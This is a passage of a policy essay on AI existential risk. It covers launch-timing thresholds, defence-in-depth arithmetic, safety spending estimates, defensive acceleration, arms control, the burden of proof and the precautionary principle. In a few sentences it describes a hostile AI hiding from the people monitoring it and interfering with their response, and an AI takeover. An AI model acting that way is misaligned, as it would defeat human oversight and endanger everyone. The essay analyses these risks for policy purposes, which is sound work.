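Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the person-affecting view a poor basis for public decisions. He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom's simple rule does allow such gambles. Under it, people with 40 years left should accept a 97 percent chance that everyone dies for a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years. They should accept less risk if each extra year is worth less than the last, but the person-affecting view still gives no weight to the extinction of later generations.

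Defenders of the view replied that it isn't selfish, because it gives equal weight to everyone alive. They also argued that creating more happy people isn't obviously a way of helping anyone. Bostrom thought that governments act more as if they were serving present citizens than all possible people. Studies by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues give each side some support. Most participants did not judge extinction uniquely bad when simply asked to compare catastrophes, but most did when told that humanity would otherwise have a long and excellent future.

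Most people probably hold a mixture of these views, and even a little concern for later generations changes the answer a great deal. The reader who rebuilt Bostrom's model considered what would happen if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The life expectancy of people alive today drops from 1,120 years to 1,008. The sacrifice is larger than those averages suggest, because about a quarter of people alive today would die during the wait.

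### When self-interest and the general interest diverge

Bostrom's formula applies to anyone deciding when to launch, as long as m₀ stands for the danger they face while waiting. For humanity as a whole, that danger is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, which is far smaller than one person's yearly chance of dying. If a successful launch removes the danger entirely, the highest acceptable risk from launching is λ/(λ + r), where λ is the yearly danger and r is the share of the AI risk that safety work removes each year. The table assumes that r is 10 percent.

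| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger while waiting | Launch when the AI risk falls to |
|---|---|---|
| A person with ten years to live | 10% | 48% |
| The average person alive today | 2.5% | 19% |
| A government that fears destruction in war | 1% | 9% |
| Humanity, if other dangers are fairly high | 0.1% | 1% |
| Humanity, if other dangers are low | 0.003% | 0.03% |

The 0.1 percent is today's hazard rate in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and the 0.003 percent is McAleese's total for natural disasters, nuclear war and similar dangers. Leaders who care only about their own or their country's survival would therefore launch at a risk many times higher than humanity should accept, even if they understood that risk perfectly. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the few politicians and company heads likely to make the decision are also unusually willing to take risks.

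Competition makes this worse. In standard investment theory, great uncertainty is a reason to wait, because waiting keeps the choice open. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are instead speeding up, although both acknowledge that AGI could be catastrophic. Tan models the race as a contest in which each side tries to move first. A government that expects to lose everything if its rival builds AGI first has a high λ, so it has reason to accept a high AI risk.

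A better safety technique could do harm in this situation. Suppose the AI risk is 15 percent and a new technique cuts it to 8. A government with the 9 percent threshold in the table would now launch immediately, though humanity would do better to wait until the risk was about 1 percent. Without the technique, the government would have waited nearly five years. If nothing else changed in that time, it would have launched at 9 percent, so the technique would still have helped. The technique does harm only if something better would have happened in those years, such as a treaty or a change to more cautious leaders.

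The thresholds also show how much of the dispute over AI depends on the size of the risk and how much on ethics. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe for rapid progress. If that were a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, which is worse than the expert meant, someone who cared only about people alive today would launch without delay. Christiano's figures imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover in well over 30 percent of cases. If a takeover killed everyone, the same person would wait at least four and a half years. Someone who counted all future people, and put other dangers at 0.1 percent a year, would wait about 22 years at a risk of 10 percent and about 33 years at 30 percent.

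## What would a better response consist of, and has it kept up so far?

The waiting times in the previous section assume that people make AI safer by delaying it. The policy of continuing assumes instead that people can achieve enough safety with money and effort while technology stays on its present course. Whether that is realistic depends on what the effort would involve, what it would cost, and how much of it people have made so far.

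### Three layers of defence

A disaster has to get past three obstacles to kill everyone, as Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg argue in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention stops it from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe. Resilience keeps enough people alive, and capable enough, for humanity to recover. The probability of extinction is therefore

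p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g is the chance that response fails once prevention has failed, and e is the chance that resilience fails once the other two have.

Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 20 percent chance of starting this century, a 10 percent chance of becoming a global catastrophe if it starts, and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone if it gets that far. The chance of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent. Halving any one of the three halves the total, and halving all three cuts it to an eighth. We can therefore compare layers by how many times a given sum of money could halve the failure rate of each. The cheap improvements to any layer soon run out, so a large budget should usually cover all three. A big asteroid is an exception, because hardly anything could stop the damage from becoming global once it has hit. In that case,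 the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food.

It is easy to get the multiplication wrong by estimating each layer separately. Suppose each layer fails 10 percent of the time in peace but 60 percent of the time during a war between great powers, and there is a 5 percent chance that such a war is under way when the danger appears. On average each layer fails 12.5 percent of the time, and multiplying three such averages gives 0.2 percent. But the layers tend to fail together. The correct figure is

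0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.6³ = 1.2 percent

which is six times higher, and the war accounts for more than nine tenths of it. The formula still holds, because g and e are conditional. If prevention has failed, a war may well be the reason, so in this example response then fails 22 percent of the time and resilience 43 percent. Halving the chance of war would cut the total by 46 percent, nearly as much as halving the failure rate of a whole layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such things risk factors, and they leave open whether it is better to work on them or on particular dangers.

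Hostile AI fits the scheme badly. The paper classes it as a danger that deliberately tries to reach everyone, and an intelligent opponent can plan around shelters and food stores in a way that a virus can't. It could also hide from the people monitoring it and interfere with their response, so it would be a shared cause of failure in all three layers. Protection against an AI takeover therefore has to come mostly from prevention, while all three layers can help substantially against pandemics and nuclear war.

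### How much to spend

In the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses similar reasoning to estimate how much spending to reduce AI risk would be justified. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

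That is the value of removing the risk completely. The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the spending removes. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

- s is the share of income that goes to safety.
- η (eta) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.
- δ (delta) is the risk that remains.
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption.

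With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent.

Jones's full model gives much larger figures. In its baseline case, a 1 percent risk of extinction arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

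| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count as much as two more present generations | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying the uncertain quantities. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. In most of the others it was zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

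Those zeros matter because forecasters disagree so much about the risk. With Jones's other values unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero when the ten-year risk is below about 0.25 percent. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is 0.38 percent by 2100, or 0.05 percent a decade. Someone who accepts that estimate and Jones's assumption about how much risk spending removes should spend nothing. If each dollar removed twenty times as much risk, the threshold would fall to about 0.01 percent, and even the superforecasters' estimate would justify some spending.

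Nobody knows how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that the pandemic's deaths were visible and its costs well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. Many proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop AI, so spending on safety is hard to separate from limits on development. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of GDP on climate change, which is far below Jones's baseline but would still be an enormous budget for AI safety.

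In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley list measures that governments could fund, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most worrying families of viruses, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

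The rest of the argument is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the reduction in risk saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. Around 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on valuing future generations. It also doesn't justify unlimited sacrifice for their sake, which Shulman and Thornley think voters would rightly reject.

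The weak point is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which is a judgement. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about our own, and to consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That does seem a low bar, and the programme would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. But the programme mainly targets pandemics. In their itemised costs, biological defences take about 94 percent of the money and AI about 3 percent, although AI is the largest risk in the figures they borrow from Ord.

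Shulman and Thornley also expect far more risk reduction per dollar than Jones does. In Jones's baseline, lowering the risk by 0.1 points would cost about a third of a year's GDP, or more than $9 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect it to cost less than $400 billion. Part of the gap may be because the two estimates cover different dangers. Countries know how to buy vaccines and masks, but they don't know what spending would keep a superintelligence under control. Both estimates still imply spending far more than anyone does now.

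Shulman and Thornley put US spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019 and worldwide spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year. The AI figure is now out of date. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and the total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. If Longview keeps up its pace, the three will give a little under $500 million that year. This excludes other donors, governments and AI companies' safety teams, so the total is certainly higher.

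In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion. That is about 200 times what the three funders will give. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025. Times of Oman's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to $769bn in 2026* (2026) cites a forecast that investment in AI infrastructure and models will reach $769 billion this year.

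AI safety research also needs computing power, which companies could take from their customers or from their work on new capabilities. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models both. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous world, without delaying any new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. This is about the most favourable result for the continuing policy in any formal model, because it achieves nearly all the available reduction in risk without delay. However, the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, and a 51 percent chance of catastrophe is still terrible.

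### What to build, and who would supply it

Differential development, which favours protective technologies over dangerous ones, can guide how these budgets are spent. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned it into a programme called d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic. He wanted builders to favour technologies that help people protect themselves without helping them attack others or putting a central authority in charge. Examples include clean indoor air, fast vaccines, software that can be proved secure, and tools for judging what is true online. He argued from history that free societies do better where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland.

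Unlike most safety policies, defensive acceleration doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which research is too dangerous, and one country can start without waiting for the others. It is weaker where the same tool helps both attackers and defenders, as with software that finds security flaws. It may also be too slow. In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin, its best-known advocate, worried that powerful AI might arrive before the defences did. He suggested building the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

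Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks why some kinds of safety appear with almost no effort while others hardly appear at all. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, had three crashes in its first year. Its sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers studied the failures and built much safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this process a safety loop. It works quickly when the customer bears the harm and everyone can see it.

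Refrigerators show both the loop and its limits. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. CFCs solved the problem customers could see, but they damaged the ozone layer. Scientists took decades to understand the damage, and no customer had a reason to pay to prevent it. Governments fixed it with the Montreal Protocol. It helped that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from the change.

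On this account, AI companies will supply some safety without being told to, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't embarrass them, but too little protection against harms that fall on everybody. Nielsen adds that the safety customers pay for can make matters worse, since a more obedient model sells better and brings in money to build a stronger one. And if one company learns to build a superintelligence that does what its makers intend, others will soon be able to build one that does something else. Nielsen's alternative is "coceleration", speeding up safety and capabilities together, with particular effort on the kinds of safety that markets neglect.

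One way to pay for that is a tax on danger, but setting the rate would be very hard. Even for carbon dioxide, whose emissions are much easier to measure than the danger in a new model, three successive US administrations put the damage per tonne at about $50, less than $10 and over $200. Nielsen acknowledges that nobody knows in detail how to make superintelligence safe, but replies that people have seldom known such things in advance, and that safety developed just in time has been "wildly successful through history".

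That record is real, but most of it comes from dangers that people could survive and learn from. Engineers could learn from the Comet's crashes because the rest of the world survived them. When a disaster would leave no chance to learn, people have to act beforehand on a shared expectation of harm, as they did with the ozone layer before it had thinned disastrously. Nielsen accepts this and notes that people don't yet agree about the threat from AI.

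The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think drastic measures would do more harm than good. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked, and expect its effects to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They would put most defences outside the model. A fraudster can ask a model for a polite email without revealing its purpose, but an email provider can filter the message and a bank can query the payment. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies would require steadily harsher rules as the models became cheaper to build, and would leave society dependent on those companies, with no practice at coping when a restriction failed. They prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and limit harm, which belongs mostly to the response layer of the three described earlier.

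Much of what they recommend is worth doing whoever is right about AI. The case against going further is less secure, because it depends on AI being adopted slowly. Hospitals and banks adopt new software slowly because mistakes can do serious damage and regulators are watching. Criminals have no such reason to wait, and AI companies use their own models in research as soon as they can. A bank's filters also can't stop an AI system that its developer can no longer control.

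### Pandemics and nuclear weapons since 2025

The response to pandemics improved on paper in May 2025, when the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, but they left its hardest part, the exchange of pathogen samples for access to vaccines, to later negotiations. The United States took no part, and its withdrawal from the organisation took effect in January 2026. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to design against a new disease, so the cut went directly against differential development.

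Screening of synthetic DNA shows both how a safety loop works and how it can stall. Companies in an international consortium carry out about 80 percent of DNA synthesis, according to Nielsen, and voluntarily check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. In October 2025 Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software often missed them. They had already worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the improved versions caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. But better software can't help with orders that nobody screens, and a buyer with bad intentions would look for a company that doesn't check. Only governments can close that gap, and in May 2025 the White House ordered a stronger screening framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one.

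Nuclear weapons are the policy's longest test. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986 and about 12,000 at the start of 2025, and treaties account for much of the reduction. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year, but the two governments had not agreed on a binding replacement. For the first time in about half a century, no treaty limited the two largest arsenals, and China's was growing quickly.

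When an arms treaty ends, the loss of information about the other side matters more than the loss of the limits, which both sides had financial reasons to stay near anyway. Inspections and data exchanges help prevent war by making it harder to mistake an exercise for an attack. A new arms race would also weaken cooperation against other risks, and in the example above, shared causes of this kind made up most of the risk.

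### Mirror life

The most encouraging case is the response to mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Proteins and DNA have a handedness, like gloves, and it is the same in all known life. In a mirror bacterium it would be reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists led by Kate Adamala warned in *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They thought it was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to make one and funders not to pay for the work. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including Adamala, who gave up that work. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss which research should be off limits, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a moratorium.

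This is the kind of foresight that Karnofsky found rare. It is also a form of relinquishment, which Joy proposed and the continuing policy is supposed to make unnecessary, though it is too limited to change the general course of biology. The conditions were unusually good, with three advantages that frontier AI lacks. Few laboratories had the skills, no industry depended on the result, and chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without making a living mirror cell.

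### The record on AI

For AI, most of the response so far has come from the companies, which test their models, publish safety frameworks and have sometimes held a model back. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven companies on their plans for keeping human-level or stronger AI under control, and none scored above a D. An advocacy group's grades are debatable, but the companies' own statements in 2026 don't suggest that anyone has since solved the problem. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Nielsen's account predicts this outcome when safety isn't profitable.

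Governments are still setting up basic safety systems. The Super Intelligence Force first met in October 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. It commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity and biology and on the risk of losing control of models, and it assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a system for reporting incidents. US aviation has had confidential incident reporting since 1976. Without such reporting, each company knows mainly about its own failures, so a safety loop has little information to work with. OpenAI had already announced a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity by October 2026, so the reporting system will start after the capability it is meant to monitor already exists.

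Defensive acceleration ought to work best in cybersecurity, since the owner of a program can search it for flaws before an attacker does. In a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA finished in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Once a repair is written, someone still has to test it and install it on every affected machine, and an attacker who studies the repair can learn where the flaw was. Microsoft released a fix two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but the attack still disrupted hospitals across England because so many computers lacked the update. When AI finds flaws faster, the number waiting for repair grows unless installation speeds up too. As with Tabarrok's antidotes, slow human steps limit the benefit of faster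 research.

Across these cases, people have done best where the danger was visible, few actors had to change and nobody lost much money. AI safety has more money and attention than it had two years ago, but AI systems have also improved quickly. Nuclear arms control has weakened. A much better response may still be possible, since countries have hardly tried spending at the level that Shulman and Thornley recommend, let alone what Jones recommends. But the continuing policy depends on a better response that mostly doesn't exist yet.

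### Surviving into a poor future

A response could prevent extinction and still leave humanity with a future far worse than it might have been. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future if we survive. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent and the future if we survive is 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. The expected value is 8 percent of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 percent. Making the future as good as feasible, with the chance of survival still at 80 percent, would raise it to 80 percent, a gain 36 times as large.

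MacAskill expects so low a figure because a society can go badly wrong in one respect while doing well in most others. Slaveholders often thought their societies admirable, and a rich, peaceful future civilisation might treat animals or digital minds just as badly without noticing. If the value of the future is the product of how well it does on many such issues, one serious mistake could lose most of that value.

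The figure of 36 depends on invented numbers and on the view that the best futures are enormously better than pleasant ones. Someone who would be content with a safe and prosperous world would replace the 10 percent with a much higher number. It is also possible to estimate the size of a gain without knowing how to achieve it. People know some ways to make a pandemic less likely, but they have no comparable list of ways to improve the values of the distant future. Still, existential risk covers more than extinction, so a response that deals only with mass death is incomplete.

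In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes how such a loss could happen without a disaster or a villain. Competition can push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming spread even though early farmers were often less healthy than foragers, partly because farming communities grew larger and could displace their neighbours. Similarly, a company or country that hands more decisions to AI may outcompete one that keeps people in charge, and others then have to copy it or fall behind. Values that put their holders at a competitive disadvantage, such as leisure or democratic deliberation, could gradually erode.

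Assadi considers three things that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a lasting advantage for defence, which would let a society keep its own ways without being conquered by more ruthless rivals. The continuing policy leaves competition between companies and states largely in place, so it has to rely on the third. Defensive technology would have to protect both people's lives and their freedom to live less efficiently than their rivals, and very little of the spending described here is meant to protect that freedom.

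## Who bears the burden of proof when the risk is unknown?

Companies are building frontier AI although most of the defences that the policy of continuing relies on don't exist yet, and published estimates of the yearly risk from AI differ by a factor of about 2,000. This evidence is too weak to settle whether the companies should carry on, so what they should do in the meantime depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. They would carry on until somebody showed that they were endangering everyone if the burden fell on critics, but would wait until they could show that they weren't if it fell on them.

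### The benefit of the doubt

Edmund Burke argued against the French revolutionaries in 1790 that old institutions hold the experience of many generations, including solutions to problems that nobody alive remembers. G. K. Chesterton made the same point in 1929 using the example of a fence across a road. He argued that a reformer who sees no use for the fence should not remove it until he has found out why somebody put it up.

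Karnofsky's case for rowing was a version of this argument, since life has improved greatly under roughly the present way of developing technology. That record supports continuing with AI only to the extent that AI resembles earlier technologies. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right to compare it to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, the record applies. But AI may differ, because no earlier technology could do the research that produced its successor.

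Change also has costs, even when it is for the better. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives the example of the United States converting to the metric system. Few people doubt that metric units are superior, but the cost of converting may exceed the benefit. Slowing AI would strand investments and require governments to build new monitoring systems.

Past failures of grand plans are a third reason for caution. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first planting grew well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth and insects that kept the soil healthy. In the 1970s, Tanzania moved some five million people into planned villages, often by force, and harvests suffered. In both cases, planners relied on a simplified picture of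 what they were changing and made sweeping changes all at once that were hard to reverse.

A worldwide authority controlling all advanced computing could fail in the same way. But a few companies that build superintelligence and hand it much of the economy would also be changing everything at once, based on an untested design. Scott's cases therefore count against both and in favour of reversible steps.

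### The reversal test

People tend to prefer what they already have. Bostrom and Ord describe a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable power, 60.2 percent chose to keep their service, and only 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. Of those with unreliable power, 58.3 percent chose to keep their service, and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one at the higher price. It is unlikely that most people in both groups happened to have the service that suited them.

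Bostrom and Ord call it status quo bias when people judge an option better only because it is the existing one. Their test for this bias applies to anything that can be raised or lowered. If someone thinks raising it would be bad, we ask whether lowering it would be good. If they say lowering it would be bad too, they are claiming that its present value is better than anything slightly above or below. That is rarely true, so they owe an explanation, and if they have none, we should suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord used the test to defend medically safe ways of raising human intelligence. People who objected that greater intelligence would do more harm than good rarely wanted everyone to be a little less intelligent.

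We can apply the same test to the speed of AI development. Many supporters of the continuing policy oppose slowing AI down, but would also oppose a government programme to speed it up by a third. They need a reason to think that the present speed is about right. That would be a strange coincidence, because nobody chose the speed with survival in mind. It depends on chip prices, investors' mood and how much each company fears its rivals.

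We can't assume that competition has already set the speed that best balances costs and benefits. Competition selects for profit, and a company doesn't pay for most of the harm that a global catastrophe would do. Bostrom and Ord respond in a similar way to the argument that evolution might have given humans the best level of intelligence. They point out that evolution selects for having descendants, which is not the same as living well.

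The drawbacks of making a change are a better answer. Bostrom and Ord play these down in the case of intelligence because they occur once, while the benefits last forever. That reply is weaker for AI because, if superintelligence is only a few years away, a system for slowing it down would have only those years to produce benefits that outweigh the drawbacks of setting it up.

A third answer appeals to the risk that any intervention might go wrong. Bostrom and Ord point out that an intervention might also go unexpectedly well, so uncertainty favours leaving things alone only if the likely losses from a change outweigh the likely gains. People who think slowing AI is too risky therefore have to say what losses they expect from it and compare them with the danger it might prevent.

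The test is weaker for large changes. The best speed could easily lie between zero and ten times the present one, so someone can reject both a halt and a tenfold acceleration without showing bias. The burden of proof falls on people who reject every modest change in either direction. Even then, the test shows only that a reason is missing, not whether AI development should be a little faster or slower.

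### What counts as the status quo?

To apply the test, we need to know what keeping the status quo means, which is unclear when the present course is accelerating. At least three things could stay the same.

| What stays the same | Policy that keeps it the same | What still changes |
|---|---|---|
| How capable the best AI systems are | Halt | People find more uses for existing AI |
| How fast capabilities grow | Pacing, if AI begins to speed up its own development | Capabilities |
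| The rules, and who makes the decisions | Continuing | Capabilities and their speed of growth |

Bostrom and Ord have a second test that helps to tell these apart. Suppose automated research is about to triple the speed of AI progress, and governments could limit computing power to keep progress at its 2026 speed. Anyone who opposes the limits is defending the present rules, whatever speed they produce. For those who support the limits, suppose that some years later the boost from automation disappears because good data has run out. With the limits still in place, progress would fall to a third of its 2026 speed. Someone who would still keep them ought to favour slowing AI today, even without any boost. Someone who would lift them does think that the 2026 speed is about right, but still needs to say why.

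Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of proposing something radical. A halt would stop some of the world's richest companies from doing their main work, and no government has enforced anything like it worldwide. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, holds that someone helping to build a machine that might kill everyone should obviously stop unless they have a very good reason to carry on.

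A temporary halt would require more people to change what they are doing now, but daily life afterwards would be much like life in 2026. Building superintelligence lets everyone carry on as usual for a while, then produces a world that nobody has any experience of, possibly for good. The immediate disruption counts more heavily against the halt, but the conservative's concern for experience and for avoiding irreversible plans is about results, so it counts more heavily against building superintelligence.

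The burden also depends on who is deciding. A company that trains a dangerous model imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, and it would coerce nobody by stopping. It is therefore reasonable for Mowshowitz to demand a very good reason from the company. A government that forbids the work does coerce people, and in a free society it normally has to justify that. But governments routinely forbid people to endanger others. Drunk driving, for example, is illegal even if the driver doesn't crash. If we accept that a company has no good enough reason to impose a risk, the case against stopping it rests mainly on whether enforcement would work and what other effects it would have.

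### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for acting under uncertainty is the precautionary principle. Its weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration: where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out the bad argument that nobody should act until the evidence is conclusive. It doesn't specify how much to do, so a supporter of the continuing policy can accept it.

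The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of a potentially harmful activity. Scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 called for this shift. On the strictest reading, nobody may go ahead with an activity until they have shown that it is safe. The 2023 open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments applied much the same rule to AI, saying that people should develop powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive".

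The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because every option carries some risk of serious harm, including doing nothing. Germany closed its nuclear power stations out of caution after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that air pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced them killed about 1,100 people a year. A cautious regulator could have cited the principle either to close the stations or to keep them open. Likewise, superintelligence might kill everyone, but halting AI development might leave people without medicines that would have saved them, or leave humanity exposed to nuclear war for longer. People who use the principle tend to notice the dangers of new things and overlook those of existing ones, which is status quo bias again.

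Sunstein's objection defeats the strictest version of the precautionary principle but not every use of it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has proposed applying it only when three conditions taken from John Rawls hold: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes that nobody could accept. Under his proposal, they should then choose the option whose worst realistic outcome is least bad.

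AI clearly meets the condition about probabilities. Whether it meets the condition about gains depends on whom we ask. A healthy young person may care little about becoming richer, but for someone who is dying, advanced medicine is the main thing at stake. The condition about outcomes is the hardest to apply. Extinction is unacceptable, but the worst outcome of a halt might be a world that never resumes AI development. If that too is an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom holds, the rule gives much less guidance. For people who could accept such a world, the rule clearly favors a halt.

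### Which mistake costs more?

We can compare the harm each mistake would do instead of asking either side for proof. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) against building such machines while nobody knows how dangerous they are. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), she argues more bluntly that people who take the worldly position, worrying greatly about over-regulation and about getting every rule exactly right, misjudge the stakes. With too little regulation we could lose everything, while the harm from too much is minuscule by comparison. Rules that go wrong will very often just slow development by accident, so they would also do comparatively little harm.

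She also thinks that if people stopped AI development, they would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting it. She compares fearing a stop for that reason to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case you could never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it.

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, focuses on how often society regulates technology too much or too little. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he writes that he finds it hard to name a single technology that society clearly regulates too little today. He expects campaigners for AI rules to push an already heavy-handed system further in the wrong direction. This doesn't answer Grace, because she is talking about how bad each mistake would be. If over-regulation were ten times as likely as under-regulation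 but did a hundredth as much harm, it would still be the lesser worry. There are also past exceptions to Barnett's pattern. Governments regulated leaded petrol, tobacco and asbestos too lightly for decades and tightened the rules only after many people had died, which nobody would be left to do after an extinction.

The best reply is that some rules would increase the danger as well as cause delay. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post that Mechanize sponsored, argues that companies can take costly precautions only while they have a lead. If the leading companies paused alone, the rest would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. A law that bound only the most careful developers could have the same effect. Such a rule would nominally err on the side of strictness, but it would raise the chance of catastrophe, which Grace counts among the serious mistakes.

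This reply weakens her claim that misjudged rules do little harm, but it does not undermine her main comparison. It supports applying limits to every leading developer at once, but is only a weak argument against limits in general. The possibility that a stop becomes permanent is a stronger objection to her comparison. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk, and that investors scared off by a pause might not return. How likely a permanent stop would have to be to change the decision depends on what people hope to gain by waiting.

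### What it is worth to find out first

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose success with superintelligence is worth 100, stopping permanently is worth 70, and catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 2 percent or 40 percent.

Someone who goes ahead without learning the true risk faces an average risk of 21 percent, so going ahead is worth 79, which is better than the 70 from stopping for good. If they can learn the risk first, they go ahead when it is 2 percent, which is worth 98. When it is 40 percent, going ahead would be worth only 60, so they stop and get 70. The average of 98 and 70 is 84, so learning the risk is worth 84 − 79 = 5, and waiting to learn it is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 5.

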